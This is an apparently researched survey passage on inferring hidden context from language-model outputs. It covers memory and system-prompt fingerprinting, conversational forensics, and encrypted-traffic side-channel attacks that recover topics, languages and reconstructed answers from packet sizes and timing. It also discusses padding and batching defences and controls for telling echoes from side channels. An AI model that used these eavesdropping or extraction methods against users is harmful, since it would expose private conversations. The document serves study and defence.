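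The classifier could also have benefited from the number of memories in the context. The paper doesn't make clear how memories were selected, but suppose each of the 15 had an independent 50% chance of being included. An observer who knew only the total could guess "present" for every memory whenever the total was eight or more. For any one memory, the true-positive rate would then be 60.5% and the false-positive rate 39.5%, an advantage of 0.21, which is about two thirds of the advantage the classifier achieved. A real observer could estimate the total only roughly, for example from the length or detail of a message. A classifier that relied on the total also couldn't distinguish a memory about a pregnancy from one about a new car. This explanation would fail if every selection had the same number of memories.

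The test was also limited to one user. The classifier was trained on many messages written for that user, so it could learn how Opus handles their 15 memories. A real observer trying to detect a stranger's pregnancy would have to learn the signs from invented users whose other memories were different, and nobody has shown that those signs carry over.

Another problem with the benchmark, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), is that many of its memories are hard to interpret without the others. For example, one profile introduces the user by name and mentions his girlfriend only several memories later. A random selection can separate memories that belong together, and the model may then write something odd that it wouldn't write if it had the complete set. The same paper reports that much of the released dataset lacks its labels. The missing labels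 matter less for the classifier, which only detects whether a memory was present, but they make it harder to check which of the classifier's successes involved inappropriate memories.

### Recognising a copied system prompt

Inferring the hidden context also has a legitimate use. Developers who sell access to a specialised chatbot may have little to protect except the system prompt, and anyone who extracts it can run it on another model at no cost. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, propose checking a suspected copy by comparing its answers with the original's.

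The owner sends the original chatbot 25 questions, collects three answers to each, and averages the three answers' sentence embeddings to get a centroid for each question. The owner then does the same with the suspected copy. Answers to the same question resemble each other under almost any system prompt, so comparing the two sets of centroids isn't enough. The owner also writes an unrelated prompt from the same field and collects answers under that one.

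Let $\mu_k$ be the original's centroid for question $k$, $\mu_k^{*}$ the suspect's and $\mu_k^{u}$ the unrelated prompt's. The controlled gap is

$$\delta_k = \cos(\mu_k, \mu_k^{*}) - \cos(\mu_k, \mu_k^{u})$$

where the cosine measures similarity and equals 1 for two centroids that point in the same direction. A positive gap means that the suspect's answers are closer to the original's than the unrelated prompt's answers are. Each question has one vote, and the owner concludes that the suspect is a copy if more than half of the gaps are positive.

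Chen and colleagues tested this on four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-plus) with questions from eight public benchmarks. For each benchmark they wrote an original prompt, a paraphrase to serve as the copy, and an unrelated prompt. They tested every pairing of a model for the original with a model for the copy, which produced 128 scenarios and 288,000 answers.

The average AUC for a single question, rather than the vote over 25, was 0.876 when the original and the copy ran on the same model and 0.725 when they ran on different models. Results across models depended heavily on which model ran the copy, ranging from 0.845 for Claude to 0.665 for Qwen. With very short answers, the AUC could fall below 0.5, which is worse than chance. On a benchmark that asks whether a film review is positive, a fingerprint from Claude scored 0.239 against a copy on GPT-4o mini.

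In the paper, the prompt explained an average of 24.4% of the variance in the similarity scores across seven benchmarks. The share was 42.9% for school mathematics problems, where a prompt can change how the model sets out its working, but only 1.7% for MLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions whose answers are mostly fixed. Detection therefore improved when the researchers kept only the questions on which the original and unrelated prompts had produced the most different answers, with the AUC rising by an average of 0.12 across models.

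The variance calculation excludes the eighth benchmark because of a loading error. The benchmark should have supplied contract clauses, but the software substituted ordinary reading-comprehension passages without warning, so prompts about analysing contracts were paired with texts that weren't contracts. This benchmark accounts for 5 of the 11 scenarios in which detection did no better than chance. Without it, the average AUC on the same model rises slightly, to about 0.89, so the error didn't inflate the main result.

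### Different prompts set different tasks

In this experiment, the unrelated prompt always set a different task from the original. If the original prompt asked for a medical diagnosis, the unrelated one might ask about drug interactions. Answers to different tasks differ in content, so they can be told apart without any subtle trace of the prompt. The high AUC is useful to an owner who wants to identify a copy, but it is little evidence that the form of an answer reveals hidden text.

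The tests with heavier paraphrasing support this view. GPT-4o mini rewrote the copied prompt, up to a complete rewrite that preserved only its function, and the AUC for copies on Claude stayed at 0.889 or higher. The method evidently detects what a prompt makes the model do, whatever its wording, which is useful against a thief who disguises the text. But two developers who independently wrote prompts for the same job would presumably also get similar answers, and the method might then flag one prompt as a copy of the other.

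The majority vote has a more basic problem with false accusations. Chen and colleagues found a positive gap for 78.6% of questions when the suspect was a copy, and calculated that a vote over 25 questions would then detect it more than 99.9% of the time, but they don't give the false alarm rate. They expect the gap for an innocent deployment to be about zero on average. If that means half of its gaps are positive, then 13 or more of the 25 will be positive for half of innocent deployments, and their developers will be falsely accused.

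If the owner required 18 positive gaps instead of 13, the false-alarm rate would fall to about 2%, but the detection rate would also fall, to about 85%. Both figures assume that the questions are independent and that 78.6% holds for every copy, although some copies are much harder to detect than others. The researchers recommend the method only for checking an existing suspicion, and describe its output as statistical evidence, not a legal conclusion.

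### The effect of a formal tone

A thief who knows about the method can try to defeat it by adding a sentence to the stolen prompt. Chen and colleagues tested three such additions on Claude, with 50 questions from each of two benchmarks. One was MMLU. The other was MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so the answers are short. The table gives the AUC:

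| Addition to the copied prompt | MMLU | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.855 | 0.978 |
| Request for step-by-step reasoning | 0.792 | 0.958 |
| Request for a formal academic tone | 0.863 | 0.547 |
| Random padding | 0.838 | 0.771 |

The request for a formal tone made the copy almost undetectable on MNLI but had practically no effect on MMLU. This fits the idea that the short answers revealed the prompt mainly through their style. MNLI allows only three verdicts, so when two prompts lead to the same verdict, the responses can differ only in how they express and explain it. The longer answers to MMLU's exam questions may have included enough subject matter in their explanations to identify the prompt in any tone.

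But the experiment can't confirm that style made the copy's answers similar to the original's, because the thief adds the sentence only to the copy. A formal tone moves the copy's answers away from the original's, whatever had made them similar before. An AUC near 0.5 means that the formal answers were about as far from the original's as the unrelated prompt's answers were. So the embedding of a short answer is very sensitive to tone, and a large change in tone can hide a similarity in content. To find out whether the earlier similarity was stylistic, the researchers would have to make all three prompts formal and check whether the copy's answers were still closer to the original's than the unrelated prompt's were.

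Random padding also reduced the AUC on MNLI, from 0.978 to 0.771, even though no particular style was requested. Part of the effect may therefore come from disturbing short answers in general. Because the tests covered one model and two benchmarks, the contrast between long and short answers is only a plausible explanation of the difference.

### Conversations on the same topic

*Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) came closer to separating manner from task. Most of its system prompts prescribe a personality, such as a concise assistant, a cheerful one or a motivational coach. A second model, called the detective, held ordinary conversations with each agent on 70 topics, such as booking a hotel room or persuading a roommate to clean. The researchers collected about 240,000 conversations using six underlying models and 40 prompts, including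 variants.

A simple classifier that used word and character frequencies, along with features such as punctuation rates, identified which of the six models was speaking with 98% accuracy. An observer may therefore be able to identify an unknown model through small talk, at least if there are only a few candidates.

Identifying the system prompt was harder. With two candidate prompts, average accuracy ranged from 78% to 97% depending on the model. With 20 candidates, it never exceeded 63% (chance is 5%). In tests on some of the prompts, the researchers could distinguish a prompt from its own short summary with nearly 99% accuracy, but from a close paraphrase with less than 80%.

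These methods require example conversations for every candidate. For their main test, the researchers instead trained a model to read two conversations together and judge whether they came from the same agent. They trained it on 15 system prompts and tested it on five others. The conversations in each pair shared a topic and an underlying model, so only the system prompt could differ. The AUC was 0.768 for one pair of conversations and 0.94 when they combined 50 conversations per agent.

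The first figure is lower than the 0.876 that Chen and colleagues report for copies on the same model, as one would expect if a difference in task is easier to detect than a difference in manner. The comparison is rough because one study scores single questions and the other whole conversations, and because the detector of White and colleagues was tested on prompts that were new to it.

The trace was strongest at the start of a conversation. In conversations of 24 turns, the AUC was 0.88 for the first three turns and about 0.77 for excerpts from after the sixth turn. The system prompt may lose influence as the conversation fills the context, or the agents may have less left to say that would distinguish them.

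The paper gives two sets of error rates for such a detector with 50 conversations. One table reports a true-positive rate of 90% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and another reports 76% at 7%. Allowing more false positives can't lower a detector's true-positive rate, so the two tables must come from different ways of combining the conversations. The method can achieve the better result, but someone who combined the conversations the other way would do considerably worse.

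### Manner, wording and meaning

The evidence that style reveals a model's memories or system prompt is mixed. White and colleagues infer that their detector relies more on content than on style. Removing all punctuation lowered its AUC by less than 0.03. When GPT-4o mini paraphrased every message, the AUC fell by 0.10, but it was still 0.94 with ten pairs of conversations.

That inference depends on what counts as content. GPT-4o mini had instructions to preserve the meaning of each message when rewriting it. If a motivational coach congratulates a customer on taking the first step towards a hotel reservation, the paraphrase will also congratulate the customer, in different words. So the test rules out a detector that depends only on particular words or punctuation habits, but a detector that recognises an encouraging or cautious manner could still pass.

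The system prompts in this study also explicitly request the style that reveals them. An assistant told to "be cheerful" is meant to answer cheerfully, so detecting that instruction doesn't depend on an accidental link like the one between an answer's length and a secret digit. Neither study ran a stricter test, in which the prompts would set the same task and tone and differ only in something the model isn't supposed to reveal, such as an internal price limit.

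### Airline chatbots and suspected scammers

White and colleagues also tested their detector on systems whose prompts they didn't know. They collected 50 conversations with each of five airlines' public chatbots, replaced the names of airlines and destinations, and removed the first exchange. The detector could tell whether two conversations came from the same chatbot, with an AUC of 0.867 for single excerpts and 0.927 for a vote over 50. But the airlines may use different underlying models, and they have different rules to explain, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the system prompt. Five chatbots are also a small sample, even if they yield many pairs of conversations.

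The other test used conversations between a simulated victim and suspected scammers on social media. The AUC was 0.96 on the raw messages, but scammers often reuse a script. After the researchers removed repeated messages, the AUC was 0.81 according to the results section (the introduction gives 0.87). The labels show only that two conversations involved the same account. Some scammers may be people, in which case the detector would be recognising their writing habits rather than a hidden prompt.

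If the method works, investigators could use it to connect fraud campaigns, and customers could check whether a provider has changed a model or its instructions without telling them. But White and colleagues warn that a personalised assistant with unusual instructions may be recognisable wherever it writes, so the method could link a person's anonymous accounts even if no message contains a fact about them. They recommend restricting the method to public commercial services and large malicious operations, and stopping a test as soon as the answers show signs of someone's private history.

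## Response length read through encrypted traffic and timing

Someone on the same Wi-Fi network as a chatbot user, or at the user's internet provider, can record the encrypted traffic and learn the length of an answer without being able to read it. Encryption hides the words but not the packets' sizes or arrival times. Researchers have used these to infer the language of a translation, the output of a text classifier and the topic of a conversation.

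This eavesdropper usually wants to know what the user asked or what the model answered, whereas the observers in the experiments on digits, words and memories could read the answer and wanted to know the hidden context behind it. Encryption hides any context the model repeats in its answer, so if a model prints its whole system prompt, the eavesdropper notices only that the answer was long.

### How size and time reveal length

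Chatbots encrypt their traffic with TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" web addresses. McDonald and Bar Or (2025) explain in *Whisper Leak* that an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a constant. Most chatbots also stream their answers, sending each piece of text as soon as the model has generated it. If every message carries one token, an eavesdropper can count the tokens and find how many characters each one has by subtracting the constant from the length of its message.

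Without streaming, the service sends the complete answer at once. Its size still shows roughly how many characters it contains, and the waiting time shows roughly how many tokens. A model processes the prompt largely in parallel but writes the answer token by token, and each token takes about as long as the one before. For an answer of $n$ tokens, the total time is therefore approximately

$$T \approx T_{\text{first}} + n \cdot t_{\text{token}}$$

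where $T_{\text{first}}$ is the wait for the first token, including the network delay, and $t_{\text{token}}$ is the time per token. In a long answer, the second term dominates.

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) measured the correlation between token count and generation time in *Time Will Tell*. It was at least 0.987 for four open models on their own machine, but only 0.37 for GPT-4o, which they accessed through OpenAI's API (its interface for developers' software). GPT-4o's time per token varied more than twofold, probably because the load on OpenAI's servers changed. An eavesdropper can correct for some of this variation by sending its own requests every minute to measure the service's current speed.

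### The language of a translation

A user's choice of language can hint at nationality or ethnicity, so Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie tried to infer which language a user was translating into. Their eavesdropper knows the source language and, for each request, calculates the number of bytes per token in the translation and the size of the translation divided by the size of the original.

Bytes per token differ between languages because a tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, which its developers build from the training data. Text in languages that are common in that data splits into long pieces, and text in other languages splits into many short ones. The translation model Tower, for example, inherited its vocabulary from Llama 2 and needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for other languages, so a Korean translation takes unusually long to generate for its size. The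 ratio of output size to input size depends more on the language itself and on how computers store it. A Cyrillic letter takes up two bytes and an unaccented Latin letter one, so a Russian translation is much larger than its English original.

The researchers measured both numbers for 1,000 sentences per language, then tried to identify the language from 50 new requests. With English as the source language, the average precision was 82.5% for Tower, 77.3% for M2M100 and 80.6% for MBart50. Random guessing among the 9 to 12 languages would be right about 8% to 11% of the time. When the researchers replaced the token count with the response time, using a client in Ohio and a server in Oregon, the results hardly changed (83.2%, 75.8% and 81.3%).

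The timing attack's results varied widely by language. It identified Chinese and Russian perfectly on all three models, but its precision was 52% for Spanish on Tower and 39% for Italian on M2M100, because the Romance languages resemble each other. The attack also needs many requests in the same language. With one request instead of 50, the average for Tower fell to 48%. The server handled only one request at a time, and a busy commercial service would add more noise.

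### The verdict of a text classifier

Companies also use language models to sort texts into categories and explain each decision. If the explanations for one category tend to be longer, their length can reveal the decision. For example, when Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, judged whether two arguments were similar, its explanations were longer for "not similar" than for "similar". This may be because differences take more words to describe, but the researchers didn't test why.

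Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie measured this on 12 tasks with two categories each. Their eavesdropper learned a length threshold from 200 known cases, adjusted it for the length of the input, and guessed one category for explanations longer than the threshold and the other for shorter ones. On Gemma 2 9B, the guesses were right 63% to 67% of the time on average (chance is 50%).

The prompts contained worked examples, as such prompts often do. The 63% and 67% figures come from examples with equally long explanations for both categories. When the researchers used three-sentence explanations for the category that already tended to get longer ones and one-sentence explanations for the other, the success rate rose by about 15 percentage points. Reversing the lengths reduced it to 55%. A company that writes its examples carelessly could make the leak much worse without noticing.

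The researchers' remote attack on GPT-4o had a success rate of about 75% using timing alone. It used examples that increased the difference in length, so the result is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a prompt with balanced examples. With exact token counts and the same kind of examples, the success rate was 87% on five of the tasks.

They also suggest, but did not test, a case that involves the hidden context directly. If a system prompt lists rules and the model explains every rule that a user's text breaks, longer answers would reveal that the text broke more rules.

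### Words reconstructed from token lengths

In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues used the length of each token, which reveals far more than the total length of the response. At the time, many services, including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, sent tokens one by one without padding. Some sent the entire answer so far in every message, but subtracting the size of each message from the next still gave the token lengths.

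Token lengths alone leave too many possible sentences. The researchers point out that even "She has a ___ and a ___", with a four-letter and a five-letter noun, has nearly 800,000 grammatical solutions. To choose among them, they trained a language model to translate sequences of lengths into sentences. They gave it the previous reconstructed sentence as context and trained it on sample answers from the target assistant, which tends to repeat certain phrases.

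The method accurately reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. In one near miss from the paper, the assistant asks for "more details" about a rash and what it looks like, while the reconstruction has "some details" and what it feels like. The wrong words have as many letters as the originals, so the error can't be detected from the lengths.

### Topics recognised in streamed answers

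McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft studied the narrower question of whether an eavesdropper can tell that a conversation is about one particular sensitive topic. They chose the legality of money laundering and used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about it. They sent each version 100 times to 28 commercially available models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Random extra spaces in the questions prevented the services from reusing stored answers. The researchers then trained classifiers on the sizes and arrival times of the packets and tested them on 20 held-out versions of the question.

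The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are right, recall is the true-positive rate, and the area summarises precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 50% here. Thirteen of the 28 models scored at least 98%, although the count in the paper's text is 17. Amazon's Nova Lite had the lowest score, 71%. Packet sizes usually revealed more than timing. For Mistral Large, the best score was 100% from sizes alone and 64% from timing alone.

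Real conversations about money laundering are rare, so the researchers also estimated the eavesdropper's accuracy with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. For 17 models, they project that the eavesdropper would catch a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms (100% precision at 20% recall).

The test was too small to establish a precision of 100%. For several models, the projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises to 50%. One false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions, would produce this drop. A precision of 100% therefore seems to mean that a test of roughly that size had no false alarms. If the true false-alarm rate were one in 2,000, such a test would still show no false alarms 31% of the time, but only about 4% of the alarms in the projection would be right. It is unlikely that all 17 models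 have such a high rate, though they were all tested on questions from the same collection. McDonald and Bar Or also call the figures projections and recommend interpreting them conservatively.

The choice of questions probably made the task easier too. Most of the 100 versions ask whether money laundering is illegal, so the answers must have been very similar, while the unrelated questions range from rainbows to coding courses. A classifier might have learned to recognise short answers to legal questions in general, and the experiment included no questions about other crimes to rule that out.

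Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues tested broader categories in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026). They sent 60 prompts 100 times each to ten open models on their own server. The prompts came from six categories, such as summarising, writing code and solving mathematics problems. Their classifier used only the response traffic and identified the category of a prompt it hadn't seen before 67.4% of the time (chance is 16.7%). The paper's abstract gives 76.7%, which doesn't match its detailed results. Total volume and packet count carry only part of this information, since a classifier with just those two kinds of measurement scored 37%, compared with 55% for one that used packet timing.

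About 96% of the time, the classifier also correctly identified which of the ten models was answering. This would help an eavesdropper who needs to know the model before preparing an attack, but the differences between models may not come from their text. The smallest burst of data barely varied within a model and took eight different values across the ten models. This suggests that its size reflects technical information in the messages, which another server might package differently.

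Pouryousef and colleagues extended the method to groups of AI agents working together. They used only the traffic between one agent and its model to identify which of ten kinds of task the group was doing, and were right 67% or 78% of the time, depending on how the agents were organised. All agents used the same small model, so differences between models can't explain the result.

### Whole conversations and partial defences

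Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, tried to recover both the user's question and the model's answer. Their eavesdropper first collects thousands of conversations with the same application, along with the traffic they produce. It then looks up the conversations whose traffic is most similar to the victim's. A language model writes a new answer in their style, while the software blocks tokens whose lengths don't fit. Another model guesses the question. The eavesdropper then sends its guesses to the application, keeps those that produce the best match and repeats the process.

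The researchers report an average success rate of 95% on medical and legal texts, but they count a similarity of 50% as success. That threshold is low for the medical texts, where the answers the eavesdropper retrieved already had an average semantic similarity of 0.86 to the victim's answer before any reconstruction. Word overlap on the legal texts is more informative. For DeepSeek's chatbot, it rose from 0.63 for the retrieved answers to 0.88 for the reconstructed ones. For GPT-4o's API, it was 0.62 after reconstruction, so the method added practically nothing by this measure.

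The difference between the two services is consistent with how they send text. DeepSeek's chatbot sent one token per message, whereas the GPT-4o API usually combined two. When tokens are combined, or batched, the eavesdropper sees only the length of each group. Batching also made topics harder to recognise. With ten possible topics, accuracy on DeepSeek's chatbot was 98% for medical texts and 93% for legal texts, compared with 73% and 81% on the GPT-4o API.

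Batching or padding by the provider doesn't necessarily protect an application built on its API. Zhang, Wu and colleagues made a chatbot with a popular web framework and GPT-4o. The framework split the batches back into tokens and sent them to the user one at a time. An eavesdropper near the user then recognised 92% of the medical topics and 89% of the legal ones.

### Which providers pad or batch

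Several companies have changed how they send answers since Weiss and colleagues reported the problem. Cloudflare, which hosts models and relays requests to other providers, announced that it had protected all Workers AI and AI Gateway customers by adding text of random length to each message.

OpenAI does the same in its API. *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a page of documentation for its Java library, describes a field of random characters as "a mitigation to certain side-channel attacks". The field is on by default, but developers who trust the network can turn it off to save bandwidth. According to McDonald and Bar Or, OpenAI introduced its fix in August 2025. NetEcho, which appeared two months later, still names Cloudflare as the only company that claims to pad its API, so its measurements of GPT-4o may predate the change.

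Microsoft (2025) said it had adopted OpenAI's method for the models it hosts on Azure. It also reported that Mistral had added a field with a similar effect and that xAI had deployed an unspecified protection. McDonald and Bar Or reported that other providers declined to make changes or didn't respond. Their attack results all predate the fixes. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anybody had used the attack outside research.

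Google and Anthropic were already batching tokens. McDonald and Bar Or estimated about 18 tokens per message for Gemini 2.5 Pro and six for Claude 3 Haiku, but suspected the companies did this to reduce network traffic or screen updates rather than for security. Zhang, Wu and colleagues found stronger protection in the official chatbots of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which combined batching with padding and sent packets of several thousand bytes. They classed these chatbots as fully defended and did not attack them.

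### How well the defences work

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve:

| Defence | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding (Azure) | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens (OpenAI, simulated) | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Extra fake packets (OpenAI, simulated) | 98.1% | 93.3% |

These reductions look small, yet Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical. The projections for rare topics partly support this. In the main survey, the attack on Azure's GPT-4o mini scored 93.4%, close to the score with padding. At that level, an attack tuned to catch 10% of the target conversations would be right in only 2.3% of its alarms. But that projection assumes odds of 10,000 to one against a conversation being on the target topic, which don't apply to an eavesdropper who already suspects a particular person.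 The attacks also improved with more training data. Batching protected GPT-4o mini unusually little, though, and for most of the other models tested, batches of five removed most of the risk.

Random padding hides the length of a word better than the length of an answer. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 15 random characters to each token, and tokens average four characters. Over 400 tokens, the total padding has a standard deviation of only about 92 characters. An answer with 40 more tokens is about 460 characters larger, so the difference remains obvious. If each message carries one token, an eavesdropper can also count the messages.

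Microsoft advises concerned users to choose services that don't stream. This hides individual tokens but leaves the total size and response time visible, and the attack on translations needed only those. To hide them, a service would have to pad every answer to the same size and delay it to the same total time. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie estimate that matching the slowest language would increase average response time by 93% for Tower and about 13% for the other two models. Matching the largest translation would increase the amount of text by 67% for Tower and 108% for the others.

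Padding and batching don't affect an observer who can read the answer, because the user's software removes the padding before displaying the text and batching changes only when the words arrive. Someone who receives an email from another person's AI assistant can still count its words, and so can a decoder trained to infer a secret digit from the word count. An eavesdropper might also be able to use the length if the service doesn't hide the response's total size, but none of these traffic studies tried to recover anything from a system prompt or a stored memory.

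## How to tell a side channel from an echo

An eavesdropper who sees only packet sizes can't be getting the secret from the words of an answer, but a decoder that receives the text might be. The decoder's score doesn't show which part of the text it used. Fairoze et al. and Holtzman and West used seven controls between them to narrow down the explanation, but an echo or an artefact could still produce the same score under each one.

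### What the controls rule out

| Control | Experiment | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests for the secret | Numbers | A model that readily states the secret when asked | Echoes in ordinary answers; rare disclosures |
| Literal-frequency baseline (a decoder that only counts digits) | Numbers | If it fails: large differences in how often each digit occurs | Number words; if it succeeds, whether the model repeats or avoids the digit |
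| Digit-stripping | Numbers | A decoder that reads digit characters | Other notations, list structure, traces of avoidance |
| Shuffled labels | Numbers | A decoder that scores well with nothing to learn | Echoes; differences between batches of answers |
| Unprotected numbers in the same context | Numbers | A decoder that recovers any number in the context | Whether the model repeats or avoids the protected one |
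| No-secret outputs | Stories | A reader that finds the word in any story | Other differences between the two prompts |
| Second reader model | Stories | A signal that only the writer can recognise | Whether the reader used a near-definition, a theme or a style |

A model can refuse to state its code and still include it in a list of random numbers, so the models' 160 refusals don't confirm that the measured leakage is genuine, contrary to what Fairoze and colleagues write. In a larger version of this control, the researchers made about 350 direct requests to each of two models acting as a personal assistant with a Social Security number in its files. Neither model disclosed the number, which puts the disclosure rate below 1% (at 95% confidence) if the requests were independent.

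A shuffled-label control can't distinguish a side channel from an echo. If a model wrote its secret in every answer, a decoder trained on the real labels would be right every time, and one trained on shuffled labels would still score 10%, which is chance. The control shows only that the secret and the answers are related.

Outputs written without a secret word are a necessary comparison because models have favourite subjects. Sonnet 4.6 often writes about lighthouses, so a correct guess of "lighthouse" needs to be compared with how often the reader would guess it when there is no secret. Holtzman and West report a single false positive in their naming test, for Llama 4. However, their no-secret prompt also lacks any instruction about secrecy, so a difference from the other stories might come from that instruction rather than the secret word.

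If a second reader recovers the secret without training on labelled examples, that also suggests the secret leaks through the content, since an untrained reader can't know which lengths go with which secrets. If the untrained reader fails where a trained decoder succeeds, the signal may be an arbitrary one, such as length, or the reader may be worse at the task.

### What is left after deleting the digits

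Deleting digits from a text removes any echo of the secret written in digit characters, but not one written in another notation, such as "seven" or "VII". Depending on how the software defines a digit, "⁷" or "⑦" may survive too. Fairoze and colleagues' claim that a decoder that sees only digit-stripped text cannot echo the secret "even in principle" is therefore true only of digit characters.

The same paper contains an example of an echo without digits. In the experiment with the Social Security number, the researchers added an instruction to use as many exclamation marks as the number's first digit. Their decoder counted the exclamation marks and recovered the digit in 68 of 70 trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 62 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus also wrote out the number in 69 of its trials, which a search would have caught, but Gemini never did. Deleting every digit from Gemini's replies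 would leave the exclamation marks in place. The test with ordinary questions included no such instruction, so this proves only that the claim is false as a general principle.

List structure could also reveal the digit. Deleting the digits from a numbered list leaves a full stop at the start of each line, so a reader can still count the items. A model with the secret 7 might give seven tips, which would be an echo because the count equals the digit. It would be a side channel if larger digits merely led to longer lists.

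A model that avoids writing "1" to protect it could also leave traces. It might use bullet points instead of numbered lists, which would still look different from the bare full stops that remain when digits are stripped from them.

The published design doesn't rule out any of these routes, but there is no evidence that the models used them. For Opus, number words seem an unlikely explanation, because a decoder that counted the digits in its answers scored little better than chance, and it would be odd for a model to repeat or avoid "seven" but not "7". The researchers could check by counting the number words, list items and bullet points in the answers they collected under each secret.

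### What lengths and embeddings can show

A decoder that receives only the length of an answer can't read its words. The word "seven" in the text would only change the number the decoder receives, perhaps from 2,134 characters to 2,140. The decoder's success on all six models is therefore the best evidence that the form of an answer can reveal a secret. The paper doesn't specify whether length means characters, words or lines, which matters a little because a line count would partly count list items.

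An observer who can infer a secret from an answer's length alone can't conclude that the secret affected the length directly. The secret might have led the model to add an example or cover a different topic, which would make the answer longer. The observer could still exploit the length without knowing why it varies.

Sentence embeddings are harder to interpret because they mix subject matter with style. Answers about music and law have different embeddings, but so may formal and casual answers, or lists and paragraphs. A positive result therefore shows that the text depends on the secret, but not that the leak is in the text's form.

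Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* that an embedding model can use many kinds of evidence to tell which of five chatbots wrote an answer (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro or DeepSeek-V3). Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They fine-tuned an embedding model on 10,000 answers from each chatbot, then changed the text in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

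| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or markup | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Markup only, with all other text replaced by "xxx" | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

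Removing the punctuation and markup lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, yet markup alone was enough for 73.1% accuracy. The words and the markup evidently carry much of the same information, so a classifier that loses one can use the other. Deleting the markup without also testing it alone would have suggested that formatting hardly matters.

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, turned this distinction into a set of tests for any feature of a text. Applied to length, four of them ask:

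- Can a decoder learn anything about the secret from length alone?
- Can it learn anything from the text once length is removed?
- Does the full text add anything for a decoder that already has the length?
- Does length add anything for a decoder that already has everything else?

The length decoder addresses the first question. Digit-stripping addresses the second, but for digits instead of length. In the researchers' example, which used tweets labelled for hate speech, the full tweets provided 0.649 bits of usable information about the label, and a list of offensive words alone provided 0.563 bits. The offensive words were nearly sufficient, but this doesn't prove that the rest of the tweets was uninformative.

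### A stricter procedure

No published experiment seems to have taken a model's answers apart in this way to find a hidden secret. The following sequence would remove echoes before it removes anything else, and would then remove one kind of form after another:

1. Delete the digits, including superscripts, circled digits and digits from other scripts.
2. Delete number words, Roman numerals and synonyms. For a secret word such as "violin", delete the word, its synonyms and phrases that define it.
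3. Flatten the markup by removing headings, bullets, bold type and tables, and joining all the lines into one paragraph.
4. Cut all answers to the same length.
5. Have a model that never saw the secret rewrite each answer in its own words.

After every step, the researchers would train a new decoder and score it on the same held-out cases.

The software must remove the words for all ten digits from every answer. If it removed "seven" only from answers written when the secret was 7, the gaps would reveal the secret. Gaps will still show that a number was removed, as in "the dwarfs lived in cottages", but not which one.

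Cutting the answers to a common length has to come after the deletions, which change the length. The limit also can't be longer than the shortest answer, because any answer below the limit would stand out. Even then, the text may still hint at the original length, since the first 150 words of a short answer may include its conclusion, while those of a long answer may be only the introduction. The opening can also be revealing by itself. Sun and colleagues' classifiers needed only a single token to identify the chatbot about half the time.

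The rewriting step mainly removes style and leaves the subject matter, though some of the original style can survive. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) reports that paraphrasing changes a text's style much more than its content, and that language models shift a text towards their own style.

Retraining is necessary because a decoder can fail on rewritten text simply for being unfamiliar with it. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), rewriting by a language model changed what classifiers predicted about the writers; for example, they more often judged the writers to be older. Similarly, a decoder for secret digits might guess 3 for nearly every rewritten answer, even if the answers still varied with the secret.

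If a decoder still succeeds after the fifth step, researchers have found something like thematic leakage. To show leakage through form, they need decoders that receive only form. They should therefore also run a decoder on length alone at each step, and one on the markup alone before the third step, as Sun and colleagues did.

It would help to test the sequence of deletions on answers with a known echo, such as the replies with exclamation marks. Deleting digits should leave their decoder's score unchanged, while deleting all punctuation should reduce it to chance. If the score stayed above chance without punctuation, the deletions would be missing some of the echo.

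### Why processing can't add information

Each step changes the text without using the secret. Let $S$ be the secret, $R$ the original answer and $R'$ the processed one. The secret affects $R'$ only through $R$, so someone who already has $R$ learns nothing more about $S$ from $R'$. In symbols, $I(S;R' \mid R) = 0$.

The information in both texts together can be added up in two ways, starting with either text:

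$$I(S;R,R') = I(S;R) + I(S;R' \mid R) = I(S;R') + I(S;R \mid R')$$

The term $I(S;R' \mid R)$ is zero and $I(S;R \mid R')$ can't be negative, so

$$I(S;R') \leq I(S;R)$$

The data-processing inequality implies that deleting, cutting or paraphrasing text cannot create information about the secret. If a decoder recovers the secret digit from rewritten answers, the information must have been in the originals. A lower bound on the leak calculated from the rewritten answers, for example with Fano's inequality, therefore also applies to the originals.

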